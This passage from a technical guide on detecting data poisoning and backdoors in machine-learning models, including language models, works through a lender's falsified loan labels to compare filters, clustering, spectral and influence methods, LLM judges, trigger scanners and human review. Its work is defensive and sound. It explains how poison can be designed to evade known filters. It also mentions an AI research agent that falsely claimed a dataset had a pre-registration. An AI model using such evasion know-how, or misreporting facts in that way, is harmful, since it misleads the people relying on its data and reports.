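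As a defence, the paper proposes measuring the association between every pair of labelled features and treating the most extreme pairs as suspicious. This would probably not help the lender, because a correlation of 0.10 is unremarkable beside the legitimately strong one between income and loan size. Comparing each pair's association with its value in earlier deliveries is more promising, and is a concrete way to follow AESIA's advice to check relationships between variables. However, this depends on the earlier deliveries being clean. Mohus and colleagues consider guaranteed clean data unrealistic, although they say that a small trusted set would strengthen their defence.

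Their experiments were on image generators and used far more poison than the attacks considered here. In the largest, they replaced 70,170 photographs of faces, 58% of the training set, to link high cheekbones with being male. The correlation between the two in one generator's output rose from −0.135 to 0.440, with no significant change in how often either feature appeared. In a separate experiment with another pair of features, the effect was statistically clear only when the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. By the paper's own significance tests, poisoned versions of that generator scored worse than clean ones on a standard quality measure, though the paper describes image quality as unaffected. The proof that column totals stay the same is sound at any size, but the experiments don't show that a few hundred records are enough to change what a generator produces.

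### When the attacker knows the filter

Keeping a column total constant is a simple case of a general method. An attacker who knows any filter's fixed rule can treat it as a constraint and search for the most harmful set of records that the filter will accept. The filter still works against mistakes and against attackers who ignore it, but passing it is only weak evidence that a record did not come from an attacker who planned for it.

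Researchers have tested five outlier filters on simple models that classify text. One filter removed records far from the average of their class, another removed those far from their nearest neighbours, and a third removed those that the trained model fitted badly. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. Existing attacks, which were designed without filters in mind, all failed. The researchers then designed attacks to pass all five filters and added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. With any of the five filters in use, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam filter and from 12% to 29% for a model that judges film reviews.

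Two weaknesses made this possible. Filters based on class averages are stable, so the attacker can predict where the boundary will be and keep the poisoned records just inside it. Filters based on neighbours are easier to mislead, because a few poisoned records placed close together count as one another's neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. In both cases, each poisoned record passes the filter, and the harm comes from their combined effect.

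The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the type of model and the test cases. Even without the test cases, the two stronger attacks raised the spam filter's error rate to between 16% and 19%, which is still a severe loss. When the developer trained the model slightly differently than the attacker expected, the filter for badly fitted records removed much of the damage, while the other filters did little better than before. Keeping the details of training private therefore helps somewhat, but only alongside a filter that depends on those details.

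Defenders can adapt as well. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studied an attack that blends real images of one class into new, very typical ones and labels them as another class. These blends cluster near the class average. A check that flagged images too close to their neighbours found every poisoned image in two standard collections, with no false alarms. The usual neighbour filter flags images too far from their neighbours, so running both checks makes evasion harder, because poisoned images must then be neither too isolated nor too crowded.

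The perfect score comes from favourable conditions. A fifth of the data was poisoned, the researchers tuned the threshold for the best result, and no attacker tried to evade the check. Another of their checks also found every poisoned image in a collection of handwritten digits, but only 54.5% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it flagged about one clean image in five. At the lender's much lower poison rate of one in 2,000, a check with that false alarm rate would flag about 200,000 clean records along with the 500 poisoned ones.

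### Whether the constraint limits the damage

A filter can be useful even against attacks it doesn't detect, because an attack that has to stay within the filter's limits may be too weak to matter.

The experiments on text models give the reply mixed support. For two image datasets, earlier researchers had proved a limit on the damage any attack could do once two of the five filters were in place, and the new attacks were less effective there. No useful limit existed for the two text datasets, and the attacks succeeded. Attackers who could change only labels did much less damage than those who could also change the content. But all of these attacks aimed to make the model worse for everyone. The lender's attacker wants wrong answers for one group and needs much less influence over the model.

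Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* that using more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They report that their defences stopped every poisoning attack they tested while reducing accuracy by at most 2%. But these defences examine and repair the trained model, and they need trusted images amounting to 1% to 2.5% of the training data. The results don't show that the data itself would have looked abnormal before training.

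Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, make the stronger claim that a successful trigger attack must leave a difference that a statistical test can find. Their test uses each of two datasets separately to find the plausible labels for the same input. A label is plausible if enough records in the dataset fit their own labels no better than the input would fit that label. If each set of plausible labels is built to include the true label at least 95% of the time, and the datasets are clean and independent, both sets will include it, and therefore overlap, at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. A successful trigger attack makes the poisoned dataset support the attacker's label where the clean one supports the true label, so the two sets overlap less often than that.

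This is consistent with the results on text models, because the test uses data from a time when the same source was clean, which those filters lacked. The theorem guarantees only that detection is better than guessing, and it covers only trigger attacks on labelled classification data. It doesn't directly apply to the lender's false labels, which involve no trigger.

The lender can test the reply on its own figures instead. If it checks each source's default rate, with the chi-squared alarm set at 17, an attacker who only changes defaults to repayments can make about 240 changes before an alarm becomes more likely than not. That brings the self-employed default rate down to about 9.6%, still above the 7% at which the lender starts approving, so the attack fails. The balanced attack passes this check but needs 1,000 false labels instead of 500. If the lender adds the check on pairs, with the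 alarm set at 22, the attacker can make only about 200 changes among the self-employed before an alarm becomes more likely than not. The attack then fails again, so in this case the reply is right that the constraint limits the damage.

It fails for smaller groups. For a group of 1,000 loans with the same default rates, the attacker needs only 50 false labels. The chi-squared value is then about 15, and the chance of an alarm is about one in five. The group size at which detection becomes more likely than not is roughly

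group size = L × 2 × r × (1 − r) / δ²,

where L is the chi-squared alarm level, r is the average of the default rates before and after the attack and δ is the difference between them. With L at 22, r at 0.095 and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 1,500 loans.

The lender can lower that figure by running fewer tests. If it names in advance the ten groups that would be most costly to approve wrongly, and tests only their default rates, L drops from 22 to about 8 and the group size to about 540 loans. For a named group of 1,000 loans, the chance of an alarm rises from about one in five to more than four in five.

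## Looking for poison through a trained model

Every check so far compares values in the data, which works poorly for photographs and free text because they have no fixed list of features. Another group of detectors starts by training a model on the suspect data. A neural network processes each record in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. The last hidden layer, just before the output, holds the information the network uses to predict a label. If a trigger predicts a label perfectly, the network should learn to respond strongly to it, and poisoned records may then stand out in the activations even though they look ordinary in the raw data.

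### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). The defender trains a network on all the data, including the poison, then runs every training record through it and saves the activations from the last hidden layer. The defender then groups the records by label and compresses each record's activations to about ten numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, splits each group in two by assigning every record to the nearer of two centres. If a group contains poison, one cluster should hold the clean records and the other the poisoned ones.

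K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. A very small cluster is suspicious, although clean classes sometimes split as unevenly as 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, was between 0.07 and 0.11 for clean classes and between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed records. The defender then divides the number of records classified under their recorded label by the number assigned to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

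With 10% of each class poisoned in a collection of handwritten digits, the method put 99.97% of records in the right cluster. Clustering the raw images put only 58.6% in the right cluster, which supports the idea that training makes the poison easier to see. The clusters can also help a person checking the data. In a test on film reviews, the smaller cluster held 479 of the 5,277 reviews labelled negative, and its most common words included the trigger, "good" and "fun". Someone could see from those words that something was wrong with the cluster, without reading all 479 reviews.

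The method works only if the network represents poisoned records as a distinct minority within their class. Chen and colleagues gave their poisoned records false labels, and they suggest that such a record still resembles its original class. Their poison made up roughly 10% to 33% of a class, and on traffic signs they couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% or less. Attackers have since needed much less. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports backdoors in models of program code that worked every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

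Rare poison is hard for k-means because the method looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between records and their centres. Cutting a large clean group down the middle already reduces them considerably. If the clean records follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction, and q is the poison's share of the class, isolating the poison is the better split only when its distance from the clean average exceeds about

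0.8 × σ / √q.

That is 2.5 standard deviations at a share of 10%, 8 at 1% and 36 at 0.05%. Subtle triggers are even harder to detect, because they may change the activations very little. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel in a small photograph.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a trained network's representation of each record, but they score records individually. For each label, the defender finds the direction in which the representations vary most. In mathematical terms, this is the top eigenvector, v, of their covariance matrix. With R(x) for the representation of record x and R̄ for the average over all records with the same label, the score is

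((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

A record scores highly if it lies far from the average along that direction. The score is squared because the sign of v is arbitrary, so poisoned records could fall on either side of the average. The defender removes the highest-scoring records and retrains from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records the defender expects in the class, so the defender needs an estimate of k. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which still uses the method, doesn't square the score and flags only values far above the mean, so it could miss the poison if v points the other way.

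The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. When the researchers added 250 poisoned images to one class, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. Where 57 remained, the retrained model misclassified 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

For this to work, poison has to account for enough of the variation in its class to determine the direction v. Tran and colleagues prove that it does if the distance between the average poisoned and average clean representation is at least

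σ × √(6 / q),

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. A share of 5% requires 11 standard deviations, and a share of 0.05% requires 110. These are not exact thresholds, because the proof gives a sufficient condition and the researchers made no effort to find the smallest constant. But the dependence on q is the same as for k-means. A few records add little to the total variation, so v follows some natural difference among the clean records instead, such as the difference between dark and bright photographs.

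Checking more than one direction helps somewhat. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found the top direction insufficient for program code and used the top ten. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison whose representations resemble those of clean records.

Neither method would help the lender in the running example, whatever the poison rate. A network computes its activations from the applicant's details, not from the label, so a borrower with a false "repaid" label has the same activations as a borrower with identical details who did repay. Defaulters may differ slightly on average from borrowers who repaid, but almost certainly by far less than either method needs. In addition, many credit models combine decision trees and have no hidden layers, so the lender would have to train a separate network just to run the check.

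### Influence scoring

Influence scoring measures how much each training record changes the model's answers on other records. Early versions measured the effect on test accuracy. Tran and colleagues point out that this doesn't work directly for backdoors, because backdoors leave ordinary test scores unchanged.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured influence between training records instead. They trained many models, each on a random half of the data, and recorded how confidently each model gave every record its recorded label. They then fitted a formula for each record z:

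expected confidence on z ≈ the sum of w(z, i) over all records i in the training half.

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including record i in training raises the model's confidence on z. Records that share a trigger raise the model's confidence on one another, because training on each one strengthens the link between the trigger and the planted label. The defender therefore searches for a group of records with unusually large total influence on each other, repeats the search from many random starting points, and removes the records that turn up most often.

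This works if the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding one more record with the trigger changes the model's answers on such records more than adding one with any other equally common feature does. The researchers argue that a successful backdoor takes the model from being unaffected by the trigger to being controlled by it, so its response must rise steeply at some point as the number of poisoned records grows.

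However, the defender may not be measuring on the steep part. In one test with 5% poison, even half the data contained so much poison that adding more made no difference. The estimated influence was then barely useful for telling poisoned records from clean ones, scoring 60.9% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers used subsets of 30% instead, the score rose to 99.3%. They could see the problem because they knew which records were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

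The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the model's accuracy on images with the trigger after the defender removed suspect records and retrained it. A figure around 85% means the backdoor is gone.

| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Influence scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
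| False labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Activation clustering did not help against the false labels here, despite its near-perfect results in 2018. Influence scoring was the only one of the three methods to work in all four cases, but it needed by far the most computing. Each experiment required training 100,000 models, which would take 69 days on a single machine at one minute per model. The defender also discarded at least 10% of the training set each time, most of it clean, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

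Influence scores would add little for the lender. It could use them to find the records that most lower the predicted risk for self-employed applicants at the affected source, but these would be roughly all 9,300 such loans labeled "repaid", a list it could also get by filtering the table. The scores would not separate the 500 false labels from the rest.

Newer comparisons are no more encouraging. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on images of military vehicles, some of which carried a conspicuous patch as the trigger. Specialised poisoning detectors and fault detectors from industrial inspection were both found lacking. The researchers' own method uses a network to compress and rebuild images, then flags those with sections the network rebuilds badly. It outperformed the others, and the network can learn from images of unrelated subjects, which reduces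 the need for a clean base set. But the attack worked only when a substantial share of the data was poisoned, and a person can easily spot the patches. The researchers automated the check because nobody will look at every image in a large open collection.

### Triggers that are also natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues also argue more broadly that no detector can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about one or the other. In one example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the labels, so every altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat. The model learned to associate hats with cats, and adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed its answer towards "cat". In another example, nobody altered the training data. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, tend to answer "tennis ball" when someone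 adds a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture, just as they would if the ball were a backdoor trigger.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found many such natural backdoors and ran activation clustering on them. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without the triggers overlapped heavily, and some clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

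The argument is convincing, though it rests on examples rather than a proof. If an attacker and honest photographers could have produced the same dataset, no analysis of the dataset alone can establish which of them did. That rules out a detector that works on any data against any attack, so a vendor who claims to have one should be able to name the assumption it relies on.

It doesn't rule out detectors that rely on a stated assumption, as all three methods above do. Nor does it apply to a defender who has information from outside the dataset. An earlier copy of the pictures without hats, or a record of who edited them, would expose the cat attack immediately. The statistical test by Esfandiari and colleagues also relies on outside information, namely an older, clean dataset.

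In some cases the defender may not need to know whether anyone planted the feature. A model that approves every loan for one particular amount is dangerous, and the lender should fix it whether the cause is an attack or a coincidence. The cause matters more when the lender has to decide whether to trust the source of the data again.

The defender can also limit the damage without finding the poison, by dividing the data at random into many parts, training a separate model on each and taking a majority vote. One poisoned record can then change at most one model's vote. This gives a guarantee, but only against small attacks. To withstand 500 poisoned records, the correct answer has to lead by more than 1,000 votes, so the lender would need more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 1,000 loans. Those models would probably be much less accurate than one trained on the full million.

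### Phantom Transfer as a test of defences

A language model can read text records and judge their meaning, which none of the methods above can do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this helps against an unusually well-hidden attack. The poisoned records are short, correct answers to everyday requests, such as an explanation that an API is "a software intermediary". A model fine-tuned on them develops a strong preference for a particular country, politician or religion that the records don't appear to mention.

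The researchers tried 11 data-level defences. One was a control that removed 10% of the records at random. Two compared word frequencies with those in reference data, and the stronger version used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference. Two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. The basic judge read up to 1,000 records, described anything suspicious and then checked every record against that description. The informed judge received a full account of the attack, including the target. Another defence used the same model to paraphrase every answer.

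The remaining five were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE (a refinement of spectral signatures), Isolation Forest, and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. The table gives the average success rate over four targets for one fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Success means the model names the target when asked for its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country.

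| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Random removal | 60% |
| Word frequency, basic | 63% |
| Word frequency, with a clean copy | 61% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 54% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 58% |
| Isolation Forest | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 32% |

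Across the four fine-tuned models, attacks still succeeded 36% of the time on average after paraphrasing, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The classifier did completely stop one of the four attacks it was tested on, the one that promoted Stalin, even though it sorted only about 30% to 40% of test records correctly. Guessing among its five categories would give 20%. But defenders wouldn't normally have thousands of labelled examples of the poison to train it on.

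The word-frequency checks and the judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records. The judges did better on other datasets. In one, the basic judge found every record with a planted nonsense word, though it also flagged 6% of the clean records. The informed judge caught all the poison in two datasets designed to change a model's personality. A GPT-5 judge that was given the code in advance removed all 1,035 records that hid quiz answers in innocent-looking replies and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A language-model judge can therefore find poison that has a recognisable sign, even an obscure one, if it has the information needed to identify that sign.

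Every record in the main datasets was poisoned, so the experiment is a severe test of recognizing poisoned records but doesn't test finding them when they are rare. In the formula n × p × s, p is 1 and the detection rate is still close to zero, so reading more records wouldn't help. Because the attack's strength depends on the poison rate, a few hundred such records in a million would probably have little effect. A developer who buys an entire fine-tuning set from one supplier has more reason to worry. A developer who has enough trusted data can weaken the attack by mixing it in.

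Poisoning every record also makes the test unfair to activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both look for a minority that differs from the clean records in the same class, and these datasets contained no clean records. The researchers also applied the methods to representations from a general-purpose text model, not one trained on the suspect data, so training could not have amplified the poison. These results are therefore weak evidence about how either method performs in its intended setting. The lack of clean records doesn't affect the results for the judges and paraphrasing, because those defences treat each record separately.

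A second version of the attack mixed 25,000 poisoned records with 25,000 clean ones and made the preference appear mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. This version also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. The researchers thought the poisoned records looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could detect them.

### Sentinel inputs after each retraining

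Even if poisoned data passes every check, the defender can still test the model trained on it. *Data Poisoning* recommends doing this with sentinel inputs. Running a few thousand of them after each retraining takes seconds or minutes, and a sudden change in the answers is easy to trace to the latest batch of data.

They miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, as an ordinary test set does, because the model answers normally without the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, so a thousand guesses would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right one.

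The lender is in a better position because its attacker uses no trigger. The model treats every self-employed applicant in the region more favourably, so any sentinel from that group can show the change. But the lender may have too few of these sentinels. If it picks 200 past borrowers at random, about two will come from the affected group of 10,000, and there is a 13% chance that none will. For a group of 1,000, that chance is 82%. Even if one or two answers change, the lender may attribute this to normal variation between training runs.

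The lender would do better to choose, say, 20 sentinels from each group that would be costly to approve wrongly. These should be real applicants whose defaults the lender has confirmed in its payment ledger, and their records should be kept out of the training data. If the average predicted risk for one group falls from 12% to 7% after a retraining, the lender knows which group to investigate. As with deliveries of data, it should compare the result with a fixed early version of the model as well as the last one. This check doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to include.

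### What post-training audits have found

An audit goes further than sentinel inputs by searching for behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on their poisoned models. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, rated the four models trained on the basic attack between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention. An unpoisoned model scored 6.4, so the tool hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

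Direct questions worked much better. The researchers asked each model questions, including ones about its favourite thing and its loyalties, and GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed wrong. It flagged a problem in every evaluation of the four poisoned models, but also in 30% of the clean model's evaluations. The questions suited this attack unusually well because it was meant to change the model's favourites. Even so, GPT-5 correctly identified the problem as a steered preference in at most 60% of any model's evaluations.

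The conditional version was much harder to find. With direct questions, the judge flagged the four models in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of evaluations, compared with 10% for the clean model. None of its explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, the attack's trigger and target. An auditor might therefore suspect one of the four models without learning why, and approve the other three.

Tools built to search for triggers have done better on simpler backdoors. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned text it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases that have unusual effects inside the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from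 most of six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

*ToxScreen* (2026) compared four ways of recovering a trigger from a finished model without its training data. One method ranked a list of candidate phrases by how often each produced the harmful behaviour, and it found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The other three used the model's gradients to construct a trigger and never found the real one. They produced strings that broke the model's safety training in a general way, and an auditor could easily mistake these strings for a planted trigger. Ranking is therefore the better method, but it works only if the auditor knows which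 behaviour to measure and has the trigger on the list.

Detecting a backdoor may be easier than finding its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models. The original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the rest. After a correction for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 models with backdoors. However, the defender needs clean models for comparison, and the alarm threshold for one of the three model families was based on a single clean model.

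Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict when it is about to switch to hidden behaviour. In models that researchers had built with such behaviour, the classifiers almost always ranked the dangerous cases above the harmless ones. This method works without knowing the trigger. However, the results may not carry over to other model families, or to an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade the classifiers.

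### Methods compared

| Method | Works only if | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Poison forms a separate minority within its class | One training run, plus one per suspect cluster | Some false-label backdoors, at about 10% of a class or more | Rare poison, subtle triggers, false labels on ordinary records |
| Spectral signatures | Poison determines the main direction of variation in its class | Two training runs and an estimate of k | Some backdoors at about 5% of a class or more | Rare poison, false labels on ordinary records |
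| Influence scoring | The trigger is the strongest feature of its frequency | Up to 100,000 training runs | False-label and clean-label backdoors in small image sets | Poison that resembles a natural feature, false labels on ordinary records |
| Language-model judge | The text contains a recognisable sign | At least one model call per record | Odd phrases, harmful content, codes it knows about | Phantom Transfer |
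| Paraphrasing | The effect depends on exact wording | One model call per record | Part of the effect of Phantom Transfer | Effects that survive rewording |
| Sentinel inputs | The attack affects the chosen inputs | Minutes per retraining | General damage, changes in groups chosen in advance | Unknown triggers, other groups |
| Direct questions | The behaviour appears without a trigger | A few prompts and a judge | Changed preferences | Most conditional backdoors |
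| Trigger search | The model reveals the trigger, or the auditor has it on a list | Many queries, sometimes access to the model's internals | Most backdoors with a fixed output | Attacks without a trigger, some variable backdoors |
| Weight comparison | Comparable clean models exist | Several clean training runs | Backdoors in the small language models tested | The identity of the trigger |

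## What human reviewers recognise and how to organise the review

How much poison a review finds depends partly on reviewer sensitivity, the s in n × p × s. The available experiments suggest that s depends mainly on what the attacker changed.

### A test with 48 professional labellers

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) built a set of 1,000 images for each of 16 published attacks, with 100 poisoned images in each set. The images came from CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in several experiments above. The researchers recruited 48 professional labellers from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set. Each labeller saw only one set, so none could apply what they had learned from another attack. The labellers saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

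| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | about 8% |
| Label and content | 10 | about 11% |
| Content only | 5 | more than 86% |

The labellers' sensitivity was therefore about 0.92 for the label attack and less than 0.14 for the content-only attacks. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison, so the labellers did little better than guessing when the label was right. The first two rows are very similar, so the labellers were probably reacting mostly to the wrong label in both cases rather than to the trigger.

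The same paper tested five automated methods for picking out clean images. People did much better than these methods when labels were false, but worse than most of them when only the image content had changed. This supports adding human review to automated checks of image data to catch false labels, but not to catch altered pixels.

The labellers also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. This error rate is tolerable when 10% of the data is poisoned, because about half of the flagged images in the label attack were poisoned. At the lender's rate of one in 2,000, reviewers with the same error rates would raise about 200 false alarms for every poisoned record they caught, so a flag can only be the start of an investigation.

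These figures come from one collection of images, each 32 pixels square. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because such small pictures are hard to make out, and sharper pictures could change the results in either direction. The figure for label attacks comes from a single set and three people. The poison rate was also 200 times the lender's.

### Smaller studies of code and text

There is little evidence on other kinds of data. In *SABER* (2024), three graduate students who knew Python well looked for poisoned examples in data for code-writing models. They caught 100% of the examples from one attack, 85.71% from a second and 3.17% from a third. They spent about twice as long on the third attack as on the first, so haste doesn't explain the misses. The 100% is hard to interpret because the paper gives no false alarm rate, and a reviewer who flagged everything would also score 100%.

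For text, *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports that two of six PhD students found the one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones. The paper acknowledges that this test is too small to support any conclusion.

None of these studies covers medical records or tables, but the code results suggest that sensitivity can range from almost zero to almost 100% within one kind of data, so a defender shouldn't adopt a single published value of s.

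### Why people miss rare targets

In the image study, about one in ten of the images the labellers saw was poisoned. A reviewer reading random loans would see a poisoned record about once in 2,000, and research on visual search suggests that s would be lower at that rate. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment on it, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found the effect with baggage scans, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

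Even experienced reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common. The specialists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than specialists did when they read the same cases in a single session where half showed cancer.

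Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account, in which people who rarely see a target can still tell targets from other items, but stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. Motor habit may also explain some of the effect, since someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times may press it again before they have finished looking.

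It's also unclear whether the effect applies to people who never learn if they were right. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when participants received feedback. In some tasks where people sort ambiguous items one at a time without feedback, the opposite happened, and as one category became rarer, people began including in it items they would previously have left out.

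Data reviewers are in much the same position as those participants, because they judge records one at a time and rarely hear about a miss. They might overlook more poison as it gets rarer, or they might start flagging more clean records. The lender has to measure its own reviewers to find out which, because published experiments can't show it, partly because they seldom use targets as rare as the lender's poison. Caruso and colleagues count anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence, and even 1% is 20 times the lender's rate.

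### Planting test records

Airports already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the US, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take further training.

The lender can do the same with loans. It picks, say, 50 loans that its payment ledger shows as defaults, changes the outcome to "repaid" in the copy that reviewers see, and mixes them with the ordinary sample. Reviewer sensitivity is then

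s ≈ test records flagged / test records planted.

If the reviewers flag 45 of the 50 test records, the estimate of s is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.79 to 0.96. The false alarm rate comes from flags on ordinary records that turn out to be sound. The estimate of s applies to real poison only if the test records resemble it and reviewers can't recognise them as tests. Flagging an income of 9,999,999 would show that reviewers are paying attention, but not that they can find a false "repaid" label. A lender worried about several kinds of attack should plant test records and calculate s separately for each.

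Test records may improve detection as well as measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that researchers tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra targets could be spread out instead. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find a larger share of the targets in the ordinary trials, whether the tests came in one burst or were scattered. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

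In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the test trials. The benefit seems to come from making people expect a particular target, so it may not extend to attacks that nobody thought to plant. Evidence from real professions is also less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A lender should therefore plant test records mainly to measure s, and treat better detection as a possible bonus.

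The planted records are false data, so they must never reach the training set. The lender should keep them only in the review copy, hide the list of them from reviewers, and confirm after each round that the training copy is unchanged. It should also keep planting them, because a detection rate measured while 5% of the records were tests may be too high once reviewers stop expecting any.

### Plausible entries and source documents

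Practice does not help reviewers if the record contains nothing to recognise. The table shows one of the 500 altered loans from the running example, next to its source documents.

| Field | Training record | Source document |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Self-employed electrician | Application form: the same |
| Yearly income | 38,000 | Tax return: 38,000 |
| Loan | 12,000 over 36 months | Contract: the same |
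| Outcome | Repaid | Payment ledger: payments stop after month 14, and the lender writes off 7,670 |

A reviewer who sees only the training record has no reason to question the false "repaid" label. The income supports the loan, and 88% of self-employed borrowers at this source did repay. Repayment is the more plausible outcome for almost any of them, so reviewers who know the business better will approve the false label more confidently.

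Checking records against the ledger takes longer than inspecting them by eye, but the extra time is worth it. Suppose a visual check takes 30 seconds and a ledger check takes five minutes. In 50 hours, one reviewer can check 600 records from the affected source against the ledger. About 15 of those are poisoned, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.95 finds about 14 of them. In the same time, a reviewer could inspect 6,000 records by eye, including about 150 poisoned ones. If that reviewer can't tell poisoned records from honest ones and flags 9% of everything, they also catch about 14, but they flag more than 500 clean records too and can't separate the two.

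Plausible data can mislead software too. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) found that AI agents doing research almost never noticed when a dataset was poisoned, and one agent said such a dataset had a pre-registration (a study plan filed in advance) when none existed. Even a skilled language-model judge has the same problem as a person if it sees only the loan record.

The comparison works only if the attacker couldn't also change the source document. If the branch that supplied the altered records keeps its own ledger, an insider could make the two agree. The reviewer should take the ledger directly from the payment system rather than use the branch's copy. For a portfolio bought from another bank, the lender could ask for the bank statements behind a sample of the loans, or compare the outcomes with a credit bureau's records.

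Other kinds of data can be checked in similar ways. A reviewer can compare a medical record with the patient's chart, or a web document with an archived copy of the page. For code, running the program on a few inputs with known answers is better than reading it. An altered photograph that people can't distinguish from a clean one is easy to identify next to the original file, and software can make that comparison. Where no original exists, as with much text from the open web, the reviewer can only judge whether the record is plausible, and s may be very low.

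### Organising the review

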